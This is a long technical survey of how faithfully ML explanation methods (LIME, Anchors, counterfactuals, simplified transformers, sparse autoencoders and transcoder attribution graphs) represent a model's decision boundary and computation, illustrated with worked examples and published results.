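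The method of simplification also mattered. On the 14-class dataset, a standard method that removes individual weights changed the network's prediction on only 1% of the low-margin inputs, while a version that removes whole units changed it on 38%. The number of errors at small margins therefore depends on whether the simplification discards information that the model uses near the boundary, as a centroid discards the direction of the residual.

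For the popular method LIME, evidence links the decision boundary to the stability of explanations. LIME relies on random samples, so running it twice on the same input can rank the features differently. Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, measured this variation on 1,000 inputs from each of two datasets. The inputs fell into two fairly distinct groups, one with almost no variation and one with a good deal. The stable group included about 69% of the inputs from a set of diabetes records, but only about 27% of those from a larger synthetic dataset.

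Madaan and colleagues predicted which group an input belonged to from the position of the nearest points on the decision boundary, with about 96% accuracy on both datasets. The boundary evidently affects how repeatable LIME's explanations are, but a repeatable explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, k-means with fixed centroids gives C the same explanation every time, even though that explanation is on the wrong side of the boundary.

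Research on whether language models' explanations are less faithful when the model is less certain offers a looser parallel, because uncertainty often goes with a small margin. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) examines *chain-of-thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. Its measure of unfaithfulness for the final answer rises when, among other things, the answer depends on reasoning steps that shouldn't support it. This measure was higher when the model's probabilities were spread over several answers, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across datasets and models (1 means that both quantities put the examples in the same order). However, unfaithfulness over the whole chain had no clear relationship with uncertainty about the answer.

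*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests how much a language model's own explanation helps another model predict the first model's behaviour. The explanations helped whether the explained model stated high, medium or low confidence. Among the leading commercial models, they helped more when stated confidence was higher, which fits the idea that explanations are worse for borderline cases. Smaller open models showed no consistent pattern. The models rarely stated low confidence, so the estimates are least precise for the least certain cases, which matter most here.

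## The same problem in local surrogates, rules and counterfactuals

Many explanation methods submit inputs to a model, record its predictions and build an explanation from the results. They don't examine the model's internals, so they have no centroids or residuals. But they still have to choose which inputs to submit and what kind of explanation to fit, and either choice can make the explanation misplace the model's decision boundary.

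### LIME and the width of its neighbourhood

LIME fits a linear surrogate to the model's predicted probabilities for many random inputs, giving the most weight to those closest to the original input *x*. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) point out that for tabular data, LIME draws these inputs from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the data, wherever *x* is, so only the weights make the explanation local.

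In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) write the weight as exp(−distance²/σ²). The *kernel width* σ sets the size of the neighbourhood, and therefore which part of the boundary the linear model describes.

Suppose a model takes two features and predicts class 1 when feature 2 is larger than the absolute value of feature 1, so its boundary is a V. The inputs R = (2, 1.5) and L = (−2, 1.5) are both in class 0, just outside the right and left arms of the V.

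| Neighbourhood | Effect of raising feature 1 at R | Effect of raising feature 1 at L |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches only the nearest arm | away from class 1 | towards class 1 |
| Takes in both arms equally | none | none |

The first row is correct. In the second row, the two arms cancel out, so even without any clustering, R and L get the same misleading explanation, which omits a feature that matters for both.

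LIME's default width is σ = 0.75√d, where *d* is the number of features. If the features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplying the density of the random inputs by their weights gives another normal distribution, which is the neighbourhood that LIME fits. Its centre lies k/(1 + k) of the way from the average input to *x*, and its standard deviation is 1/√(1 + k), where k = 2/σ².

| Features | Default width | Position of the centre (0% = average input, 100% = *x*) | Spread, relative to the data |
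|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.06 | 64% | 60% |
| 20 | 3.35 | 15% | 92% |
| 100 | 7.5 | 3% | 98% |

With 20 features, the "local" neighbourhood is almost as wide as the whole dataset and centred much closer to the average input than to *x*.

Laugel and colleagues saw this effect with only two features. They trained a random forest on two interlocking half-moons of points and plotted LIME's lines for three inputs. The lines had similar slopes even though the forest's boundary ran in different directions near each input. One line sloped up where the nearest stretch of boundary sloped down.

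They then measured *local fidelity*, which is how well the linear model separates the forest's two classes within a small sphere around the input. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They compared default LIME, LIME with a width they tuned for each dataset, and their own method, which finds the nearest input with a different prediction and samples around that input instead of around *x*.

| Dataset | LIME | LIME, tuned width | Sampling at the boundary |
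|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the width solved most of the problem on the half-moons but helped little on the real datasets. One likely reason is that a narrow neighbourhood may not reach the boundary. Yadav and colleagues point out that any reasonable neighbourhood of an input far from the boundary contains only one class, which makes the explanation vacuous. Similarly, the measure can't score a sphere that contains only one class, and Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a radius too small to reach the boundary is a problem.

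LIME's coefficients therefore estimate the boundary's direction but not the margin. Someone with the full linear model could calculate the distance from *x* to the line where its output is 0.5, but users normally see only a list of features and weights. They also don't see the region where the linear model is accurate, and Dasgupta and colleagues note that if this region is unspecified, nobody can tell whether the explanation applies to another input.

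Choosing the width well is somewhat circular. *Green LIME* (2025) says that setting a reasonable width is difficult, if not impossible, when the decision surface is unknown, but people usually run LIME because they don't know the decision surface. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists several variants that set the width automatically, including one that trades fidelity against stability.

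### Local fidelity in newer surrogates

A linear surrogate can also fit a curved boundary poorly. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) argues that a surrogate needs enough capacity to capture the boundary while staying simple enough to read.

Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, tested both problems on five datasets. Their method, HF-LIME, samples only near the input and fits a surrogate made of straight pieces that can bend. They compared it with LIME and with LEMON, which also samples near the input but fits a single linear model. The error is the root-mean-square gap between the surrogate's output and the model's predicted probability. These are the results for one simple classifier on a dataset about wine:

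| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.103 | 0.071 | 0.065 |
| 1.0 | 0.258 | 0.224 | 0.188 |
| 2.7 (LIME's default) | 0.652 | 0.303 | 0.245 |

A surrogate that always predicts a probability of 0.5 can't have an error above 0.5, so LIME at its default width did worse than a surrogate that ignores the input. The comparison is probably a little unfair to LIME, though. If the features were standardised, the test points at that width were typically about 10 units from the input, while LIME's samples were about 5 units away, so much of the test measured how well LIME's surrogate extrapolates.

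The tiny errors in the first row don't necessarily show that the surrogate is faithful either. If the model's output hardly changes within a very small neighbourhood, a constant fits it almost perfectly but gives no information about the boundary.

Averaged over all datasets, models and widths, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. Better sampling seems to have helped at least as much as a more flexible surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues averaged the error over each neighbourhood, so these figures don't measure the error that remained at the boundary.

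### Rules that cross the boundary

*Nothing Else Matters* (2016) introduced Anchors, which gives explanations an explicit scope. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "education is high school or less". Its *precision* is the probability that another input fitting the rule gets the same prediction, and its *coverage* is the share of inputs that fit. According to *MAnchors* (2025), the method looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision meets a chosen threshold with high probability.

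Precision measured on the inputs that occur in practice equals Dasgupta and colleagues' sufficiency. But Anchors has to estimate precision from samples. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) explains that, for text, these samples are random alterations of the original text that keep the rule's words. A rule with a precision of 0.95 on altered copies could have a higher or lower precision on real documents.

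The loose and tight rules for the 38-year-old farm worker in the earnings data came from thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95. Raising the threshold cut the share of exceptions among the records that fit the rule from 5.2% to 2.1%, but it also reduced coverage by 77%. The decision boundary still ran through the region the tight rule covered.

One condition in the tight rule is that "fnlwgt" is at most 116,736. This variable is a census weight, an estimate of how many people the record represents, which is an odd basis for predicting someone's income. The model may really rely on it, or the condition may just happen to exclude some exceptions, and we can't tell which from the rule's precision.

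Precision also doesn't show where the exceptions are. Suppose a rule covers a square, inputs are spread evenly over it, and a diagonal boundary cuts off one corner. At 95% precision, the cut can reach 32% of the way along each side. In a cube it can reach 67% of the way along each edge, because a cut of the same relative length removes a smaller share of the region as dimensions are added. Every input near that corner is close to the boundary or across it, but the rule and its precision are the same for all of them.

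The edge of a rule can also suggest a change in prediction where there is none. Each condition in an Anchors rule compares one feature with a threshold, so the rule covers a box-shaped region. Where the box stops short of the model's decision boundary, two nearly identical inputs can fall on opposite sides of the box's edge and still get the same prediction. Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, show that Anchors and two other rule-based methods, LORE and EXPLAN, approximate a slanted straight boundary in overcomplicated ways. They also show that five runs on the same input and data gave different rules, because the methods depend on random samples.

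### Counterfactuals and the margin

A counterfactual explanation is an input similar to *x* that gets a different prediction, as in "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been €10,000 higher". Of the methods in this section, it gives the most information about the margin. Dasgupta and colleagues observe that if the counterfactual is the nearest such input, every input closer to *x* must get the same prediction as *x*.

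There is often no nearest input with a different prediction, because one can always move slightly closer to the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, therefore look for the nearest *flip point*, where the two classes tie. The distance to it is the margin. The nearest flip point for R, just outside the V, is (1.75, 1.75), at a distance of 0.35. For L it is (−1.75, 1.75). The two flip points correctly show that feature 1 works in opposite directions for R and L, which LIME's wide neighbourhood concealed.

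In practice, the distance to a counterfactual is only an upper bound on the margin, since the search may have missed a closer one. Yadav and colleagues search by stepping outwards from the input in random directions until the prediction changes. With 100 features, a random direction is nearly parallel to a flat boundary, so the distance to the boundary in that direction is typically about ten times the shortest distance. Trying many directions reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

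The margin also depends on how one measures distance. Under different measures, the smallest change may be a large change to one feature or slight changes to several. A counterfactual shows only one point on the boundary, so it doesn't reveal another stretch that is almost as close but in a different direction.

### Counterfactuals without data behind them

A counterfactual can describe a model accurately but still be absurd as advice. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a network that predicted credit card defaults with 81.8% accuracy on test data. The network predicted that one woman would default. If only her current bill changed, it would have to fall from $3,913 to −$2,310,000 to reverse the prediction. This counterfactual describes the boundary faithfully, and it revealed a flaw in the model that the accuracy figure had not.

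In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) give a test for less obvious cases. They call a counterfactual *justified* if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the decision boundary. An unjustified counterfactual lies in an isolated region of its predicted class that contains no such example.

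Their procedure approximates the path by a chain of short hops:

1. Find the nearest training example that the model correctly assigns to another class, and draw a ball around the input that just reaches it.
2. Fill the ball with random points and keep those that the model puts in the other class.
3. Link any two of these points that are closer than a small distance ε. Points with a chain of links to the training example are justified.
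4. Extend the search outwards to more distant training examples, in case the remaining groups connect to one of them.

They also ran three counterfactual methods on the most vulnerable inputs, where at least a quarter of the other-class points in the ball were unjustified.

| Data and model | Inputs with unjustified points nearby | Justified counterfactuals for vulnerable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63–70% |
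| Half-moons, random forest | 37% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 84–100% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 93–100% |
| Recidivism, random forest | 81% | 94–98% |

The middle column shows the risk, and the last column shows how often the methods avoided it. On the recidivism data, four in five inputs had an unjustified pocket nearby, but at most 6% of the counterfactuals for those inputs landed in one. The two Boston rows show that the risk depends on the model as well as the data.

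Laugel and colleagues suspect that inputs far from the boundary are at more risk, because the search has to cover a larger ball. If so, counterfactuals tend to fail far from the boundary, whereas centroids are least reliable at small margins.

An unjustified counterfactual is faithful to the model, because the model does change its prediction there. Its distance from the input is a correct upper limit on the margin. The error comes when a user assumes that the pocket around it is typical of the other class. In a companion paper, *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) found that 17.8% of counterfactuals in a two-dimensional example had no connection to the training data, though they had chosen the model's settings to produce such pockets.

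### Two models with the same prediction

All of these methods depend on the exact shape of the boundary, which the data often do not determine. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but for one input on which they agreed, the contributions SHAP assigned to the features differed clearly between the two models.

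Counterfactuals also varied between models. On a German credit dataset, when two models made the same decision about a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for the other. On breast cancer data, a linear regression had many counterfactuals that changed only one feature, while a random forest with a similarly low error rate had none.

These examples illustrate that explanations can differ, but not how often they do. They also don't show that any of the explanations was unfaithful, since two models with different boundaries should get different explanations. It would be a mistake to treat either explanation as the reason patients have diabetes or applicants are poor risks, because an equally accurate model would have led to a different one.

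Bordt and colleagues are mainly concerned that a company can exploit this freedom. The company can choose the model, the explanation method and settings such as LIME's kernel width. It can also choose which counterfactual to show, and a single credit applicant may have more than 100. Many methods also query the model on unrealistic inputs, where the company can change the model's behaviour without affecting any real decision.

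Yadav and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the company commits cryptographically to one model and one set of explanation settings, then proves to each customer, without revealing the model, that it used them. This stops the company from picking a convenient width for each customer. But the width it commits to may still be a poor choice, so a correctly computed LIME explanation can still describe the wrong stretch of the boundary.

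## Simplified transformers and sparse feature dictionaries

People often want an explanation of a model so that they can predict its behavior on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether simplified versions of small transformers are useful for such predictions. They simplified one part of a network, ran the simplified and original versions on the same inputs, and measured how often the two agreed. This is the same substitution test, but with familiar and unfamiliar inputs scored separately.

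### How a transformer matches brackets

The first task was to predict closing brackets in strings such as ([]{}). The right answer depends on the most recent unclosed bracket, which may be far back in the string. The training strings contained 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones.

A transformer finds the right bracket through *attention*, which lets each position in a sequence draw information from earlier positions. The network computes three lists of numbers for each position, called a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key of every position so far, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and averages the values using those weights. The queries and keys therefore determine how much information the current position takes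 from each value.

Each network had two layers with one attention unit, or *head*, in each. The first head appeared to calculate the depth at each position. The second used the depth to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Friedman and colleagues simplified this second head, whose queries and keys have 32 numbers each, in three ways:

- *Clustering*: run k-means on the queries and keys separately, and replace each one with its nearest centroid.
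- *Dimension reduction*: keep only the part of each query and key that lies along a few main directions, found with a standard method called singular value decomposition.
- *Hard attention*: give the highest-scoring position all the weight instead of spreading it over several.

They fitted the clusters and the main directions to 1,000 training strings. Hard attention needs no data.

### Four dimensions out of 32

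The simplified network kept only four of the 32 dimensions, yet it made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Clustering produced a similar gap. Someone who tested either summary only on familiar patterns would have judged it an excellent description of the network, then underestimated how well the network handles new patterns.

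A string of 30 brackets can have about 9.7 million patterns, so nearly every fresh string from the training distribution has a pattern the network has never seen. Friedman and colleagues also tested such strings, and the results were almost identical to those for long strings with new patterns. The set of familiar patterns was unusual because it contained only short strings. Length alone doesn't explain the gap, though, because the gap also appeared on new patterns of up to 32 brackets.

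The simplified head kept the distinction between odd and even depths, which the main directions strongly encode, but lost some precision about depth. When the network has to predict a closing bracket, the matching opening bracket is always an even number of positions back. When the simplified head made an error, it usually chose a position that was too far back by an even number of steps.

The original network was right about 75% of the time on strings nested more deeply than those in training. A version with eight dimensions made mistakes similar to the original's at shallow depths, so it could help explain them. But it failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

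Hard attention had the opposite problem. It was slightly more accurate than the original on the deeply nested strings and matched it on every other test set. For example, suppose the head gives a weight of 0.4 to the correct bracket, which is square, and 0.3 to each of two round ones. The average leans towards round brackets by 0.6 to 0.4, so the original network may predict a round one. Hard attention puts all the weight on the square bracket and gets the answer right. An explanation based on hard attention would identify the position that matters most but leave out the weight on the other two, which causes the original's mistake.

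### A copying head in computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger networks that predict the next character in computer code. They trained the networks on Java functions and tested them on new Java functions and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Each network had four layers of four heads, with 64-dimensional queries and keys. The researchers reduced the number of dimensions in one head at a time and measured agreement with the original network only where the original was right.

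Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on the other languages. Java functions with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, possibly because code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket.

The gap was small when the network had to predict spaces and Java keywords, which mostly depend on nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. One attention head in the last layer mattered most for repeated names. Reducing that head to 16 dimensions lowered agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

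This head appears to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and raises the probability of whatever came next. If a function has already used the name "totalPrice" and the text now reads "totalP", the head would raise the probability of "r". This copying requires a precise match, so small differences between keys can change the result. An average over all 16 heads and all types of character would have mostly hidden the damage.

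### Two reasons for the gap

Friedman and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the summary depends on the data used to fit it. If the network represents very deep brackets along extra directions, a summary fitted to shallow strings will drop those directions, and fitting it to more varied data might help. They compare this to early research on the retina, in which researchers used simple bars and grids as stimuli and so could not have discovered cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

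The other explanation is that the network may need a feature that accounts for little of the variation between representations. Features that are rare in training or hard to compute can be represented weakly, and both k-means and dimension reduction favour whatever varies most. More varied data would not necessarily solve this.

The first explanation suits the deeply nested strings. The second is more convincing for the new patterns, because the summaries failed even on fresh strings from the same distribution as the 1,000 used to fit them.

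The summaries can also work on unfamiliar inputs. In a further test, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. The summaries worked as well on new combinations with "jump" as on familiar instructions. Friedman and colleagues point to an earlier finding that networks which handle this test well represent "jump" much like the other verbs, so a summary fitted to those verbs would also cover it. The summaries did slightly but consistently worse on command sequences longer than any in training.

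All these networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a chain of components could cause larger discrepancies.

### From one centroid to many features

A centroid has to stand for everything about a representation at once. Researchers who study language models now often use *sparse autoencoders*, which describe a representation as a sum of several parts. The procedure has three steps:

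1. Calculate a score for each of a large number of *features*, usually many more than there are numbers in the representation.
2. Set most of the scores to zero, for example by keeping only the 50 highest. The remaining scores are the strengths of the active features.
3. Multiply each active feature's vector by its strength, and add up the results and a constant vector.

The rebuilt representation is

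ĥ = b + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_m v_m

where v₁ is the vector of the first feature, a₁ is its strength, *m* is the number of features and *b* is the constant. Training adjusts the scoring rule, the vectors and the constant to make the squared length of the residual, ‖h − ĥ‖², as small as possible while few features are active. Researchers then work out what a feature represents by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

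*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that k-means solves a restricted version of the same problem, in which each input has only one active feature and that feature's strength is always 1.

Suppose a dictionary contains the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the constant is zero, and the representation is h = (2, 0.9). The last column uses the linear readout from earlier examples, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, where a positive score means "cat".

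| Rule | Rebuilt representation | Length of residual | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 0.9) | 0 | 4.6 |
| One feature, strength fixed at 1 | (1, 0) | 1.35 | −2 |
| One feature, any strength | (2, 0) | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two features, any strength | (2, 0.9) | 0 | 4.6 |

The k-means version changes the prediction from cat to dog. Letting the strength vary restores the cat label but loses most of the score, which adding a second feature restores. The number of possible descriptions also grows quickly as features are combined. Fifteen centroids can distinguish only 15 groups, while 15 features with three active at a time allow 455 combinations, even before counting differences in strength.

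Fel and colleagues compared k-means with two less restrictive methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), on three image classifiers, one class of images at a time. PCA can combine all of its vectors with any weights, whereas NMF allows only additions.

| Relative rebuilding error | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
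| NMF | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| PCA | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

K-means had the largest error on all three networks, as expected, but its concepts changed much less than those of PCA when the researchers used different subsets of the data. Its rebuilt representations also stayed closer to real ones, so a centroid may be a less unnatural replacement in a substitution test than a vector rebuilt by PCA.

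Sparse autoencoders don't completely remove the problem of borders between explanations. If the 50th and 51st highest feature scores are nearly equal, a tiny change in the representation can swap which of the two features is active. Two almost identical inputs would then share 49 active features and differ in one.

### What the rebuilding error contains

The residual of a sparse autoencoder is usually far from zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examines whether this residual is random noise or something more systematic in three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

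The autoencoders' error was surprisingly predictable. A linear formula applied to the original representation explained 70–95% of the variation in the squared length of the error. Another explained 15–72% of the variation in the error vector itself, depending on the autoencoder. This means the autoencoders consistently failed to learn whole groups of directions. Larger autoencoders also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so an average error is a poor guide to how well the features describe any particular token.

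The rest of the error, which no linear formula could predict, may be harder to remove. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied, it stayed roughly constant as the number of features grew by orders of magnitude, with the number of active features held fixed. A better method for choosing the active features reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly affected the unpredictable part. The researchers also trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error, and the one trained on the unpredictable part rebuilt its target less accurately and found features that were harder to interpret. They conclude that larger dictionaries may not be the best way to explain more of a model.

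Both parts of the error affect the model's output. Researchers measure this with the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −log(p), where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Putting the rebuilt representation into the model raises the loss. Engels and colleagues found that adding either part of the error back reduced this increase roughly in proportion to the part's size.

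Researchers often report such results as the share of the loss "recovered", compared with deleting the representation. This can make an autoencoder look better than it is. Suppose the normal loss is 3, deleting the representation raises it to 11, and using the rebuilt version gives 3.4. The autoencoder has recovered (11 − 3.4) / (11 − 3) = 95% of the loss, but the increase of 0.4 over the normal loss means the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) has fallen by a third.

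Researchers have debated whether these errors are unusually harmful. Engels and colleagues recount that Gurnee (2024) found the autoencoder's errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same length. Later studies found no such difference when they compared the errors with changes in the direction from one real representation to another, probably because a random direction in a high-dimensional space mostly misses the directions that later layers use. On this reading, the errors do about as much damage as moving the representation the same distance towards that of an unrelated text.

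### Good scores from random networks

A small reconstruction error and readable features are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found what a model learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, autoencoders had similar reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores on transformers with random weights and on trained ones. A random network has learned nothing, so a feature's readability may come partly from patterns in the text that pass through the network.

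The features can also depend on the random starting point of the autoencoder's training. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* tested this on a small transformer that performs modular arithmetic. The reconstruction error stopped improving after 20 passes through the data, but the feature vectors from different starting points kept growing more similar for over 1,000 passes. Their average similarity eventually reached 0.73 on a scale where 1 means identical directions, or 2.44 times the level expected from random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports cases with limited computation where the error seemed to have settled while the similarity was still within 1.5% of chance.

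Different sets of features can all be accurate, just as there can be several reasonable ways to divide a map into regions. But if training stops when the error looks stable, a user may mistake an arbitrary set for the one the model uses.

### Replacement models and error nodes

Autoencoders describe a representation at one point in the network, not how the network gets from one layer to the next. Each transformer layer usually contains attention and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small fully connected network that processes each position separately. A *transcoder* is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input using a few active features, so it imitates a step of the computation.

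In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders for an 18-layer language model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. In their version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every MLP with these features gives a *replacement model*.

The largest replacement model for the 18-layer network chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy cases by including only prompts where the original was right but gave its answer a probability below 80%. Few other fidelity scores focus on these less confident predictions, where simplified accounts should be least faithful.

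Ameisen and colleagues modify this model to explain individual prompts. For each prompt, they fix the attention weights at their original values and add an *error term*, h − ĥ in the notation above, wherever the features fail to reproduce an MLP's output. These changes guarantee that the model's output on that prompt matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is faithful.

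The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the parts of the prompt and the active features contribute to the output. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows three main paths, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through features for their first letters, to a feature that promotes "DAG". Each arrow's value is the strength of its source feature multiplied by a weight, and a feature's score before thresholding is the sum of the values on its incoming arrows.

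Error terms appear in the graph as *error nodes*. They have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a reader can see how much each one affected the output but not what caused it. Cluster paths, by contrast, do not show the residual at all. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, which makes these graphs, calculates the effects of error nodes as well as those of features and input tokens.

### Scoring a graph's completeness

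Two scores summarise how much of a graph's influence comes from error nodes. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the input tokens entirely through features. The *completeness score* gives partial credit by averaging, across nodes, the share of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

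For example, suppose 80% of the influence on an output comes from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error node.

- Replacement: 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60
- Completeness: (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.78

The replacement score falls quickly as paths get longer, because some influence is lost at every step. Ameisen and colleagues report the scores for one prompt with two kinds of transcoder:

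| Features contribute to | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| their own and all later layers | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| their own layer only | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The features in the second row capture nearly as much at each step but need more steps. In another example, the average path had 3.7 steps with single-layer features and 2.3 with the others. As a rough check, if each step kept 80%, about 60% would remain after 2.3 steps and 44% after 3.7.

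Making a graph readable removes still more. Ameisen and colleagues prune away the nodes with the least influence and count them as errors. For another acronym prompt, they give these results:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams that illustrate the researchers' findings are simpler than the underlying graphs, because they group similar features and leave out parts that seemed uninteresting. The researchers deliberately didn't score these diagrams, so the graphs' scores don't apply to the version that most readers see.

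The names of the scores can also cause confusion. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, calculates them when a user selects and groups part of a graph. This calculation counts only influence through the grouped features as explained, so a score for a user's selection is not comparable with one for a full graph.

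### What the scores leave out

A graph can have few error nodes and still miss the important part of a computation. Because attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph correctly attributes the answer "B" to features for the "B" in the question, but doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as the right year. The same limitation affects induction heads, the copying mechanism that Friedman and colleagues damaged by reducing dimensions. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless".

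The features may also produce the right output through different steps from the original model's. With single-layer transcoders, the graph for one prompt showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The cross-layer version merged repeated features into one, so this loop disappeared from the graph. If the original model contains the loop, the simpler graph is unfaithful even if its numbers are accurate.

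To look for such differences, Ameisen and colleagues changed a representation in both the original model and the corrected replacement and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). But the discrepancies grew over further layers, and larger dictionaries did not fix this. The two models always match on the unmodified prompt, so only an intervention could have revealed the problem.

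Unusual inputs are also a problem for these graphs. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling and capitals, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. The failure was at least visible in the graph, whereas Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks gave a definite but wrong prediction with no warning.

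### Measurements from 2026

More recent scores are higher, but they mostly come from small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) introduces software for training cross-layer transcoders and reports results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The features explained about 70–80% of the variance, and the graphs had a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. A graph can therefore score high on completeness even though its features leave 20–30% of the variance unexplained. That may be reasonable if the unexplained part has little influence on the output, but the score also doesn't account for anything hidden by fixing the attention weights.

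*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that write facts to a memory that lasts between conversations, manage them by adding, updating or deleting entries, and read them to answer questions. For Qwen-3 with 0.6 billion parameters, the replacement model's most likely token matched the original's 98.7% of the time. These prompts had a fixed format and were probably much more predictable than those in Ameisen and colleagues' test, so the gap between that test's 50% and this result doesn't show that transcoders have improved by that much.

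High agreement also didn't guarantee a useful explanation. Mao and colleagues compared switching off the ten most important features for each operation with switching off random features. In the smallest model, switching off the important features lowered the probability of the model's choice by an extra 0.26 for managing memories, but made no detectable difference for writing or reading.

Short lists of features also seem to capture less in larger models. For writing facts in the 4-billion-parameter model, switching off 100 features instead of ten raised the effect only from 0.70 to 0.72. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the effect from 0.22 to 0.36, which suggests that the computation was spread over more features.

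A model's most likely token may be easy to match in general. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a language model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the top of its output distribution. A partial account could therefore predict the most likely token while missing much of what determines the probabilities of the other tokens.

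*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the approach to FLUX.1, an image generator. It replaces all 32 MLPs under study at once, without error terms, and compares the resulting images with the originals on 512 prompts. Reconstruction error was larger in the part of the network that processes the image than in the part that processes text. The paper attributes this to the image part doing most of the combining of text and image information, which would mean that the features are least accurate where the computation is most complicated.

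### The case for a partial account

Ameisen and colleagues accept that their graphs describe only part of the model's computation, but argue that the graphs are still useful as a source of hypotheses. If a graph indicates that one feature activates another, researchers can suppress the first in the original model and see whether the second weakens. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. In their case studies, the main mechanisms usually behaved as predicted, although these tests were fairly coarse. Researchers at several other organisations have since joined Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues in replicating and extending the method.

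Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count usefulness on practical tasks as a virtue of an explanation, distinct from how well the explanation fits the data researchers had when they produced it. Friedman and colleagues' four-dimensional summary fit those data very well but failed on new data, so a test on a new task can provide evidence that a fidelity score doesn't.

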